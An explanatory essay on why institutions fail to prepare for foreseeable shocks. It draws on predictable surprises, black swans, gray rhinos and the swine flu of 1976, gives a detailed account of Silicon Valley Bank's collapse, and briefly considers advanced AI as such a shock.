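# Why foreseeable shocks find institutions unprepared, and what this implies for advanced AI

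## What makes a shock foreseeable but hard to grasp

A shock is foreseeable but hard to grasp when informed people expect the direction of a large change but have not worked out its date, speed or effects. Examples include a steep rise in interest rates and a pandemic. Warnings precede such shocks, often for years, and few people dispute them. Yet when the shock arrives, the people and institutions it hits have done little to prepare by putting in place money, rules, skills or equipment to reduce the harm.

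Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, expected interest rates to rise and failed after they did. On a results call in January 2022, the chief executive of its parent company, SVB Financial Group, called further rises in short-term rates "increasingly likely" and expected a "significant positive impact" from them. The *2022 Q1 CEO Letter* forecast an extra $100–130 million of interest income a year, before tax, for every further quarter-point rise. In October, after rates had risen, management told its supervisors that interest income would now fall, and on 10 March 2023 the bank collapsed. Higher rates had cut the value of its long-dated securities while depositors were taking money out, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. Management had correctly predicted that rates would rise and had estimated what the bank would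 earn from this in the short run, but had done far less to work out what it would cost.

### Four kinds of foresight

A person may foresee some things about an event and not others: whether it will come, when it will come, how fast it will unfold, and what it will do to them. The everyday phrase "seeing it coming" covers all four. Scholars of war have long distinguished between them. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes Richard Betts's definition of strategic surprise, in which the victim does not appreciate "whether, when, where, or how" an adversary will strike. With a change in interest rates or a virus, no enemy chooses the place and method, and the speed and effects matter more.

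The same change can be harmless or ruinous depending on its pace. Suppose an investor holds ten-year bonds bought in equal parts over the past ten years, so that a tenth of them matures every year. If interest rates rise by four percentage points over a decade, all the old bonds mature in that time, and the investor reinvests the money at higher rates. If rates rise that much within a year, nine tenths of the bonds still pay the old rates at the end of it, and an investor who has to sell them takes a loss.

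Between the world wars, France expected another German invasion and built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the German border. In 1940 the German army went around it through Belgium. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*, uses this as an example of people learning too precisely from the past. That account is a little too simple, since the Germans had also come through Belgium in 1914. Still, the French foresaw the invasion and spent heavily to prepare for it, but misjudged how it would reach them.

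The missing knowledge was different before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody in the United States government knew the date, the number of planes or the targets. The Harvard scholar Max Bazerman lists what the government did know in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006). Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers had tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 officials learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven American airliners at once and to crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reports had also described lax airport screening.

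Institutions can study a shock's effects without knowing when it will come. A bank can calculate what a rise of four percentage points in interest rates would do to it without predicting when rates will rise, and an airline can ask what a passenger with a small knife could do. So "nobody could have known when" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. These calculations are limited, though, because they depend on guesses about how other people will react. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, overestimated how likely their depositors were to stay.

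### Predictable surprises, black swans and gray rhinos

In a 2004 book, Bazerman and Michael Watkins called the September attacks a predictable surprise, meaning a disaster that strikes even though those in charge had the information to expect it. To prevent one, leaders have to recognise the threat, prioritise it over other business, and mobilise the people and money to counter it. Failure at any stage is enough to let the disaster happen. *Predictable Surprises* (Bazerman and Watkins, 2008), the paperback edition, gives each stage a chapter and traces the failures to cognitive biases, how organisations divide their work, and the influence of special interests.

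The stages help show where a failure occurred. Bazerman thinks the Clinton administration recognised the danger of aviation terrorism, because Vice-President Al Gore's commission on aviation security had described it, but ranked it too low. He thinks the Bush administration then failed to recognise it. Mobilising would have been cheap compared with what followed. Bazerman puts the price of sealing every cockpit door on planes flying in the United States at about $1 billion. On climate change, he thinks governments now largely recognise the problem but put other things first.

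Bazerman words his definition in two ways, one requiring only that the necessary information was available and the other that leaders were already aware of all of it. The September 11 attacks fit only the looser version, since by his own account the FBI, the CIA, the aviation regulator and others each had some of the information. But the looser version covers too many cases. After almost any disaster, a determined reader can find clues in somebody's files, and hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was, makes those clues look more obvious than they were.

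Taleb's black swan, by contrast, is an event that lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as though they could have predicted it. He counts the September 11 attacks as a black swan for the victims, though certainly not for the perpetrators. Bazerman and Taleb therefore classify the same attacks in opposite ways, partly because they define the event differently. Bazerman argues that a type of attack was likely and that a hole in the defences was known, while Taleb is talking about this particular attack, which he thinks could happen only because the defenders had not thought it worth guarding against.

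Institutions can expect a shock and still fail to prepare for it, which is how a foreseeable but hard-to-grasp shock does its damage. Taleb assumes that people who expect a shock will be ready for it. He argues that if the risk had been reasonably conceivable on 10 September 2001, planes would have had locked bulletproof doors and the attack would have failed, and that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, they would have had a warning system. "What you know cannot really hurt you," he writes. This is partly true against a thinking enemy, who looks for whatever the defender has neglected, but it is false as a general rule. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive knew that interest rates were likely to rise and told investors so, yet the bank was unprepared when they did.

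Two of Taleb's points still hold. Surprise depends on the observer, so the same shock can be routine for one institution and fatal to another. And because people cannot list every danger in advance, he advises them to make themselves robust to wrong forecasts instead of putting all their effort into making better ones.

Michele Wucker, a policy analyst and former financial journalist, coined "gray rhino" partly because she had heard "black swan" used too often as an excuse. She uses the term for a danger that is very likely to arrive, would do great damage and should be visible in advance (Kalb, 2016, *Q&A with Michele Wucker*). In her terms, an elephant in the room is by definition something nobody does anything about, whereas people facing a gray rhino can choose whether to act. *Move Over, Black Swan* (Wucker, 2016) describes five stages in how people respond: denial; muddling, when everybody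 knows about the problem and finds reasons to leave it alone; diagnosing; panic; and action. Wucker observes that people are least likely to act early, when acting costs least and works best.

Wucker got the idea from Argentina. In 2001, some months before the country defaulted, she wrote about a proposal to write off roughly 30 percent of its debt. Bankers called to tell her that everybody thought this was necessary but that they would lose their jobs if they said so publicly. The creditors did not accept the write-off and later lost more than 70 percent. Ten years later, traders and bankers talked openly about Greece's debt, and early in 2012 private creditors agreed to a large restructuring. Wucker treats this openness as an important difference. Two cases cannot establish that, especially since she had publicly urged Greece to avoid Argentina's mistake. Nobody knows whether a 30 percent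 write-off would have saved Argentina, either. But the two cases do show that people sometimes act on an obvious threat in time, which is easy to miss when such shocks are called surprises.

Even when a shock is obvious, its effects can be hard to foresee. Wucker ranked shocks to financial markets second among her top five rhinos of 2016, citing very low interest rates and the Federal Reserve's attempts to raise them. She expected the harm to fall on emerging markets, high-yield bonds and distressed debt. This was not foolish, but a bank treasurer who accepted all of it could still have thought a portfolio of long-dated securities quite safe.

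In *gray rhino*, a page on her own website, Wucker reports that Taleb himself denied that the Covid-19 pandemic was a black swan, saying it was neither unforeseeable nor improbable. But someone can accept that a pandemic is likely and still have no idea how many masks a hospital would need.

### The steps from a forecast to preparation

Six things have to happen between a warning and a defence that works.

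1. Someone makes a forecast. When this goes wrong, either nobody names the danger, or they name it so loosely that no one could act on the forecast or prove it false.
2. The people who would have to act believe it. Where they do not, they may repeat the forecast in speeches and still budget as if next year will resemble this one.
3. They work out its effects on themselves. Silicon Valley Bank stumbled here: in November 2022 its supervisors at the Federal Reserve (2022) wrote that its simulations of interest-rate risk were "not reliable".
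4. Someone gains by acting. If nobody does, people agree in private and wait, as the bankers did over Argentina.
5. They make a plan and keep it up. A neglected plan survives on paper while the stocks expire, the contracts lapse and its author takes another job.
6. The plan fits the event. If it does not, the defences may be in perfect order and in the wrong place, like the Maginot Line.

The number of steps alone makes preparation difficult. If each of the six steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have succeeded, the chance that all six succeed is only about 26 percent (0.8⁶). These odds are invented, but they illustrate how preparation can be rare even when each step usually works. Fixing one step may also help less than expected. A perfect forecast, with the other five steps unchanged, would raise the chance only to about 33 percent.

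Different people can take different steps. If a regulator orders every bank to calculate the effect of a four-point rise and hold money against the result, a bank's managers can prepare without believing the rise will happen or hoping to profit from guarding against it. The regulator then has to pick the right scenario and make sure the banks calculate the effect honestly.

Bazerman and Watkins's stages of recognising a threat, prioritising it and mobilising against it cover much of this. Recognition includes both forecasting the threat and believing the forecast, priority depends a good deal on who gains by acting, and mobilisation produces the plan. The stages fit less well when a leader recognises a threat and ranks it high without having worked out what it would do to the organisation, or when an organisation mobilises fully for the wrong event.

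### Advanced AI as a candidate

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do at least most of the intellectual work of skilled people, including AI research. Systems that can do AI research might help build their own successors, which could speed up the change. Advanced AI may be a foreseeable but hard-to-grasp shock because many informed people expect AI systems to keep becoming more capable, but disagree about when they will reach this level and how quickly the change will happen. Its effects on a particular hospital, ministry or employer are even harder to predict. Whether it is this kind of shock depends on how closely it resembles past ones.

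*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, says that many effective altruists, members of a movement that had worried about AI for years, were arguably underprepared for a "chat-gpt moment", in which people who had paid no attention to AI suddenly felt what it could do. This is one writer's impression, not a survey result. If that impression is right, these effective altruists had expected the technology to advance but had not thought through how the public would respond.

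## Right about the direction, wrong about the date: forecasts, false alarms and hindsight

Before 2022, forecasters were right that interest rates would rise but wrong about when, how fast and how far. They had predicted higher rates in most of the previous twelve years, when rates stayed low or rose only a little, and they expected the eventual rise to be slow and small.

### Twelve years of predicted rises

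In December 2008 the Federal Reserve cut the federal funds rate, the overnight rate between banks that it uses to steer other interest rates, almost to zero. Most forecasters expected it to rise soon. In August 2010 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the economic forecasts behind the US federal budget, expected three-month Treasury bills to yield 2.8 percent on average in 2012–2014. It expected ten-year Treasury bonds to yield 4.7 percent in those years and 5.9 percent in 2015–2020, according to Fortune's *CBO ignores Treasury rally* (2010). The bills actually yielded less than 0.1 percent, and the bonds averaged about 2.2 percent in the first period and about 2 percent in the second. Reviewing its record, CBO (2023) listed the downward trend in interest rates among its sources of error.

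Private forecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale. Financial Advisor's *Overestimating Yields* reported that in Bloomberg's surveys from January 2009 onwards, forecasts of the ten-year yield a year ahead were too high by an average of 0.68 percentage points. Torsten Sløk, then an economist at Deutsche Bank, drew a chart of the pattern that circulated for years, and suggested subtracting the average error from each new forecast. At the end of 2014 forecasters expected a yield of 3 percent for 2015, which the subtraction lowered to 2.4, according to Ritholtz (2014), in *Wall Street Economists = Consistently Wrong on 10-year Rate*. The yield ended 2015 at about 2.3 percent. In mid-2017 Sløk (2017) again applied the correction, lowering a forecast of 2.9 percent to 2.3, but a year later the yield was about 2.9 percent, as the forecasters had predicted.

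Some of the predicted rises did come. The Federal Reserve raised its rate to about 2.4 percent by the end of 2018, then cut it almost to zero in 2020. Forecasts of short-term rates were also better than their reputation. The Cleveland Fed's *Interest Rate Forecasts in Conventional and Unconventional Monetary Policy Periods* (2015) compared business economists' forecasts for 2009–2014 with those for 1990–2008. Errors were mostly smaller in the later period, largely because the Federal Reserve had promised to keep short-term rates low. Only the year-ahead forecast of the ten-year yield got worse.

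Bond prices also contain a kind of forecast. If investors cared only about average returns, a ten-year bond would yield roughly the average short-term rate they expected over that period, and a long yield far above the short one would mean that they expected rates to rise. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) tested this on American data from 1961 to 2019 and found that when long yields were unusually far above short ones, the long yields tended to fall afterwards. Perhaps investors made the same mistake as the surveyed economists, or perhaps they did not expect rates to rise and wanted extra yield for the risk of holding long bonds. Bond prices alone are not enough to tell which.

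The surveyed forecasters overestimated the three-month bill rate a year ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points between 1981 and 2019. Farmer and colleagues argue that a rational forecaster could have kept erring in the same direction. They treat the short-term rate as the sum of a permanent part, μ, which drifts and need not return to its earlier level, and a temporary part, x, which fades. The forecast for h quarters ahead is then μ + ρʰx, where ρ, a number below one, sets how slowly the temporary part fades. If the rate falls from 4 percent to 1, a forecaster who thinks the whole drop is temporary predicts a return towards 4, while one who thinks it is permanent predicts that the rate will stay at 1.

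Quarterly ups and downs give little evidence about which of them is right. In the paper's simulations, forecasters who began too confident of a return to the old level were still far from the truth after 70 years of data. The researchers chose the starting beliefs that best reproduced the real errors, so the simulations show that reasonable people could be wrong for that long, but not that the surveyed economists reasoned this way.

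### What forecasters expected in 2021

In early 2021, the people who set American interest rates expected hardly any rise. In their quarterly projections that March, 14 of the 18 policymakers at the Federal Reserve thought the federal funds rate should not rise before the end of 2022, according to the June edition of its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021).

| Date of projection | Median for end-2022 | Highest individual projection for end-2022 |
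|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| June 2021 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| September 2021 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| December 2021 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Actual rate, end-2022 | 4.4% | |

These projections show what each policymaker thought the right policy would be, so they are not quite forecasts. But the same committee then set the rate, which makes the miss more striking. The policymakers had misjudged inflation. In the December edition of the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), their median projection for inflation in 2022 was 2.6 percent and the highest was 3.2, but inflation turned out to be nearly 6. Fifteen of the 18 thought inflation was more likely to exceed their forecast than to fall short of it, but they did not expect to be wrong by so much. Traders in interest-rate futures did no better on rates, pricing in about three quarter-point rises for 2022.

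Nobody on the committee projected a rate above about 3.1 percent for any year up to 2024, or for the longer run. The Federal Reserve raised its rate past that level in November 2022. DeLong notes in *Nobody Expected Our Current Interest-Rate Configuration* that the long-term real rate, which is adjusted for inflation, jumped by more than a percentage point between early March and mid-May 2022 and by another 1.5 points between late August and early October.

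Forecasters therefore expected rates to rise some day, but they knew when only at the very end. By December 2021 all 18 policymakers projected at least one rise in 2022. They did not know how fast rates would rise. Central banks and international bodies had described the effects in outline. Wilkins (2024), in *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*, lists warnings about "snap-back" risk from the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England in 2017 and 2018. These institutions feared that investors would suddenly demand much higher returns for holding long-term or risky assets, which would strain the financial system. Yet many of the funds that managed British pension schemes' exposure to interest rates had not anticipated how large the 2022 shock could be.

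### How false alarms lower the credit of the next warning

In September 2021 the economist John Cochrane posted a chart of the failed interest rate forecasts on his blog, in *Interest rate survey* (Cochrane, 2021). The first lesson he drew was "Just you wait." He compared the forecasters to a hypochondriac who dies at 92 and whose tombstone says he told everyone he was sick. He also recalled the "peso problem" of the early 1970s, when the price agreed in advance for Mexican pesos implied that the currency would fall, though it did not fall until 1976. The Federal Reserve started raising rates six months after Cochrane's post.

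Someone who had stopped listening by then was being reasonable, up to a point. Suppose a bank treasurer thinks it equally likely that a forecaster has insight, in which case 70 percent of the rises she predicts happen, or that she simply predicts a rise every year, in which case 20 percent do. One failed prediction cuts the odds that she has insight from 1:1 to 3:8, because a forecaster with insight fails 30 percent of the time and one without it fails 80 percent of the time. Five failures in a row cut the odds to about 1:135. The treasurer should now ignore her forecasts, but there is still the ordinary 20 percent chance of a rise in any year, so he would be wrong to treat her discredited warnings as a sign of safety.

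How strongly people react to false alarms in practice is less clear. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where more of the earlier warnings had been false. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned residents of the South Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 had threatened it and struck further north, they found that the earlier false alarms had little to do with who evacuated. Perhaps this is because a hurricane that narrowly misses still gives people plenty of evidence that the danger was real, whereas a predicted rise in interest rates that never comes gives them none.

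### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

Preparing for an event that does not come can also do harm. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, explain why officials were so worried. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919. New strains typically appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next, and every earlier one had caused a major epidemic. Two popular theories about flu cycles also pointed to a pandemic at about that time.

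In March the government's vaccine advisory committee favoured vaccinating the whole population. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the disease broke out on a large scale. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later.

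During the preparations, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study on monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The programme went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million of some 200 million Americans. By mid-December the Center for Disease Control had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, six of them fatal. The syndrome struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The Center suspended the programme, and the flu never came. Federal, state and local authorities had spent about $125 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation on top of its legal costs.

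The next health secretary asked two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised the experts for being too confident in theories built on thin evidence, and the officials for deciding more than they had to at the time and for not settling in advance what would make them reconsider. Making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, but Ford took both in March, months before he had to decide on injections. Neustadt and Fineberg did not fault officials for taking the threat seriously, but they also thought the planners had paid too little attention to the long-term credibility of public health agencies, which false alarms damage.

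Hansen and Tickner are milder, writing that even with hindsight it is not at all obvious that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew and what was at stake. Both verdicts can be true, because buying the vaccine was a sensible gamble and storing it would have avoided the injuries, although the country would then have been slower to vaccinate if the flu had come.

### How often warnings prove false

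The 2013 chapter also tries to count false alarms. While the European Environment Agency was preparing its first volume of ignored warnings, published in 2001, its editors invited industry to submit cases in which regulators had acted on a danger that turned out not to exist. They received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner then searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had described as this kind of over-regulation. Only four proved to be false alarms: swine flu, the American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize because of a crop disease. The disease did come back, but did far less damage than the year before. About a third of the 88 dangers were real, and in about another third the science was still unsettled.

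Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced goes further than this count can support. A case qualified only if regulators had acted and scientists were at least 67 percent confident that there was no harm. This definition leaves out false alarms that nobody acted on, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. It also leaves out every unsettled case, some of which will turn out to be harmless. And because the 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, four out of 88 is the share of accusations that proved correct, not the share of warnings that prove false. To find the second number, someone would have to list all the warnings made in some field, including forgotten ones, and check each one.

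Few fields keep such a list. Surveys of interest-rate forecasts come close, because economists answer the same question every quarter and the answers stay on file.

### Hindsight bias, signals and noise

Without a written record, people misremember what they expected. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had happened. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34 percent on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students who were told a false outcome also tended to rate that outcome as more likely. The bias remained in a further experiment,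 in which he asked students to answer as if they had not known the result.

With Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff also tested memory for real forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. The researchers later asked them to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher estimates than they had for events they believed had happened. A banker who recalls knowing in 2021 that rates would rise sharply may be sincere but mistaken, so projections with a date and a number, like those in the table, are better evidence than memoirs.

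Hindsight also hides competing evidence. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied what American officials knew before Japan attacked their fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials expected war within days. In September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were lying in the harbour. But Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in many other ports, and much of the other evidence pointed towards an attack in Southeast Asia, so the Honolulu message looks damning only when read on its own and after the event. Wohlstetter called the clues to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material "noise". She argued that the officials failed because they had too much noise, not too few signals.

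She also described how false alarms made the problem worse. In the week before the attack, the naval command in Hawaii had checked seven reports of Japanese submarines near the harbour, all of them false. On the morning of the attack, a destroyer reported sinking a submarine more than an hour before the first bombs fell, but the commanders were still waiting for confirmation when the planes arrived.

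To judge any predictable surprise fairly, one has to ask how many equally good warnings the same people had received, and how many of those warned of events that did not happen.

### When preparation is worth its cost

A warning that will probably prove false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the chance of the event, L the loss that preparing would prevent and C the cost of preparing. Preparing makes sense when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If the preparation would not work, L is zero, no matter how much damage the event would do.

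The swine flu figures in Hansen and Tickner illustrate this. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If a similar pandemic had come in 1976 and vaccination had prevented half of the damage, it would have saved $1.95 billion. The planned cost was $135 million, so vaccination was worth it if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent (135/1,950). An official who put the chance at 10 percent should have gone ahead, because the expected saving was $195 million. But she should also have expected a 90 percent chance that no pandemic would come and that she would face a hearing about wasted money.

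Lawsuits brought the programme's total cost to about $225 million, which raises the break-even chance to between 11 and 12 percent. A 10 percent risk would then no longer have justified the programme on financial grounds, but it still would have once lives were counted. A one-in-ten chance of saving 16,500 people would save 1,650 lives on average, far more than the known deaths from the vaccine.

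When the date is uncertain and an institution has to pay for protection every year, p becomes the chance that the event happens this year. Suppose protection costs $3 million a year and would avoid a loss of $100 million, so that the break-even chance is 3 percent a year. If the chance is 5 percent a year, the average wait is 20 years, and an institution that pays until the event happens will spend $60 million on average to avoid the $100 million loss. If the chance is 2 percent a year, the average wait is 50 years and the average bill is $150 million. Protection then costs more than it saves, even though the event is bound to happen eventually.

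After 2009, investors who protected themselves against higher interest rates too early could lose more than they saved. An investor in ten-year Treasury bonds lost about 18 percent in 2022. Suppose that holding short-term bills instead, which hardly lose value when rates rise, would have cost 1.5 percentage points of return a year. Switching to bills would then be worthwhile on average only if the chance of such a loss were above about 8 percent a year. An investor who switched at the start of 2009 would have given up 19.5 points by the end of 2021, slightly more than the switch saved in 2022, while one who switched at the start of 2018 would have given up only 6.

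The chance also changes from year to year, and the decision should change with it. In June 2021 the median policymaker wanted no rise before 2023. But the Federal Reserve also published a range of 0 to 2.1 percent that, based on past forecasting errors, had about a 70 percent chance of containing the rate at the end of 2022. That left very roughly a 15 percent chance of a higher rate within eighteen months, or about 10 percent a year. If long-term yields would have risen with the short-term rate, that was enough to justify the switch to bills, even though a large rise was still unlikely.

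The calculation is different again for a bank or pension fund, because an 18 percent fall in the value of its bonds can cost it far more than 18 percent. If the fall forces it to close, it loses the whole business, so protection is worth buying even when the chance of a fall is much lower. Moving only a third of the bonds into bills costs a third as much as moving them all, and may be enough to keep the institution open. It is cheaper still to work out what a rise of four percentage points in interest rates would do to the institution. That takes some weeks of staff time at first and a small update every year, so an institution can afford it through a long run of false alarms.

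## How higher interest rates broke Silicon Valley Bank

To estimate what a large rise in interest rates would do to Silicon Valley Bank, its managers needed three figures: how much the bank had invested in bonds, the duration of those bonds, and the bank's equity. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Equity is the value of a bank's assets minus its debts, including what it owes depositors.

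### Why bonds lose value when rates rise

Suppose an investor pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $2 a year and returns the $100 at the end. If new ten-year bonds then start paying $3 a year, nobody will give $100 for the old one, because it pays a dollar less every year. Its price falls by $8.53, the present value of those ten missing dollars at an interest rate of 3 percent. A bond with one year left pays only one dollar less in total, so its price falls by about 97 cents.

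For small changes in yield, the loss follows a simple formula:

ΔP/P ≈ −D × Δy

Here P is the price, y the yield and D the duration. D is the average number of years until the bond's payments arrive, weighted by each payment's present value and then divided by 1 + y. For the ten-year bond, D is about 9, so the formula predicts a loss of about 9 percent for a one-percentage-point rise in yield, slightly more than the true loss of 8.5 percent.

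Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $212 billion of assets at the end of 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its review of the failure, securities made up 55 percent of those assets, and the company had classified 78 percent of the securities as "held to maturity". These held-to-maturity securities came to about $91 billion and had an average duration of 6.2 years. Most were mortgage bonds from government-backed issuers, which carried little risk of default. But at that duration, each one-point rise in yields would reduce the securities' value by about 6.2 percent, or $5.6 billion. The bank's equity was $15.5 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

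| Rise in yields | Estimated loss on held-to-maturity securities | Loss as a share of equity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $5.6 billion | 36% |
| 2 points | $11.3 billion | 73% |
| 3 points | $16.9 billion | 109% |
| 4 points | $22.6 billion | 146% |

The actual loss on these securities at the end of 2022 was $15.2 billion. The bank also had losses of $2.5 billion on securities it was free to sell, but its equity figure already reflected those. At market prices, it had only about $0.3 billion of equity left, before tax and before counting any value in its deposits.

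The table uses the duration at the end of 2022, and a manager working a year or two earlier might have started from a lower figure. American homeowners can usually repay a mortgage early, and many do when rates fall. When rates rise, they keep their low-rate loans, so investors in mortgage bonds wait longer for their money and the bonds' duration increases. *Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2025) examines the securities of American banks with at least $100 billion in assets. At the 80th percentile of these banks, the portfolio's duration rose from 3.3 years at the end of 2020 to 6.0 in the third quarter of 2022. A bank that used its 2020 duration in the calculation would have estimated only about half the potential loss.

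### Long bonds and short-term deposits

The bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. While investors were putting large sums into start-ups, the assets of the bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. In 2021, deposits rose from $103 billion to $191 billion. Lending grew more slowly than deposits, and management put much of the new money into long-term securities. In *Bank Oversight*, his testimony to Congress as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Barr (2023) said management wanted higher yields and profits. The bank's securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021.

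Depositors could withdraw their money at any time. Deposit insurance covered only the first $250,000 of each customer's deposits, and 94 percent of the money deposited at the bank was uninsured. Many customers also knew one another or had the same investors.

Banks measure interest-rate risk in two main ways. They estimate how a change in rates would affect net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid), usually over the next year. They also estimate how it would affect the economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything the bank will receive minus the present value of everything it will pay. Silicon Valley Bank looked safe on the income measure because the interest on many of its loans rose with market rates, while many of its depositors received no interest. On the economic-value measure, it had exceeded its own limits on and off since 2017.

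The directors' main statement of how much risk they would accept covered only the effect on income of a one-percentage-point fall in rates spread over twelve months. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, which examines the parent company's risk management, found that reports of the broken limits went to the board's risk committee, but found no evidence that the full board heard of them.

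In April 2022 managers dealt with the broken limit by changing the model to assume that deposits would stay longer. Cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, and this gain is larger the longer they stay. With $191 billion of deposits, adding one year to their assumed duration adds about $1.9 billion to the estimated gain from a one-point rise. The bank's actual change was different, but it similarly lowered the estimated risk even though the bank had sold nothing and bought no protection. A consultant's study supported the new assumption, but the bank had little history for its many new deposits, and rising rates usually make depositors move their money sooner.

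Managers were also removing the bank's hedges, contracts that gained value when rates rose and so offset some of the loss on its bonds. They started to cash in the hedges at a profit in March 2022, and by July they had removed the rest of those protecting the bank's income from higher rates. Short-term yields had risen above long-term ones, which often happens before a recession, and managers worried that rates would soon fall and reduce the bank's income. Their preferred measure also indicated that the danger was a fall in rates. The hedged share of the bank's securities fell from about 12 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.4 percent a year later, according to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

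The bank had only a short time to sell its bonds without a large loss. At the end of 2021 its unrealised losses, the amount it would lose by selling at market prices, were about $1.6 billion. By 31 March 2022 they were about $7 billion, almost half of its equity, according to a *Fortune* article by Robert Litan and two co-authors that Fuster and colleagues quote. The Federal Reserve had by then raised its rate only once, by a quarter of a point, but bond yields had risen earlier, so a treasurer who waited for proof that rates were rising would have missed the best time to sell.

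From July 2022, the bank had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to meet withdrawals in a stress test it designed itself. It failed repeatedly, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short of the amount needed to cover 30 days of withdrawals in the test. In October it switched to milder assumptions, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to examine it the following year.

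### The run

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and would raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. Investors and customers took this as a sign of distress. On 9 March depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85 percent of its deposits. For comparison, Federal Reserve reviewers cite an estimate that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

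The bank might have borrowed from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. But it had pledged little collateral there, had not tested the arrangement in 2022, and could not move its securities there quickly enough. The reviewers judged that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, but might have made its failure more orderly.

Many of the warning signs had been public. The bank reported the market value of its held-to-maturity securities every quarter, even though losses on them did not reduce the equity on its balance sheet. Yet on 1 March 2023, of the 24 analysts who covered the company, 12 recommended buying its shares, 11 holding them and only one selling. Some investors had noticed the signs, and bets against the shares had been growing since April 2022.

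### What supervisors had told banks since 2010

American regulators had described this danger more than a decade earlier. In January 2010, with short-term rates close to zero, they jointly told banks to measure how an increase would affect them and to reduce their exposure where necessary (Federal Reserve, *Interest-Rate Risk; Interagency Advisory*). Banks commonly tested a rise or fall of two percentage points. The regulators warned that this might not be enough and recommended testing three and four points as well (quoted in the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2010). On the figures in the table, a two-point rise would have left Silicon Valley Bank with some equity, but a three-point rise would have left it with none. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Advisory on Interest Rate Risk* (2010), presented the advisory as a reminder of principles already in force.

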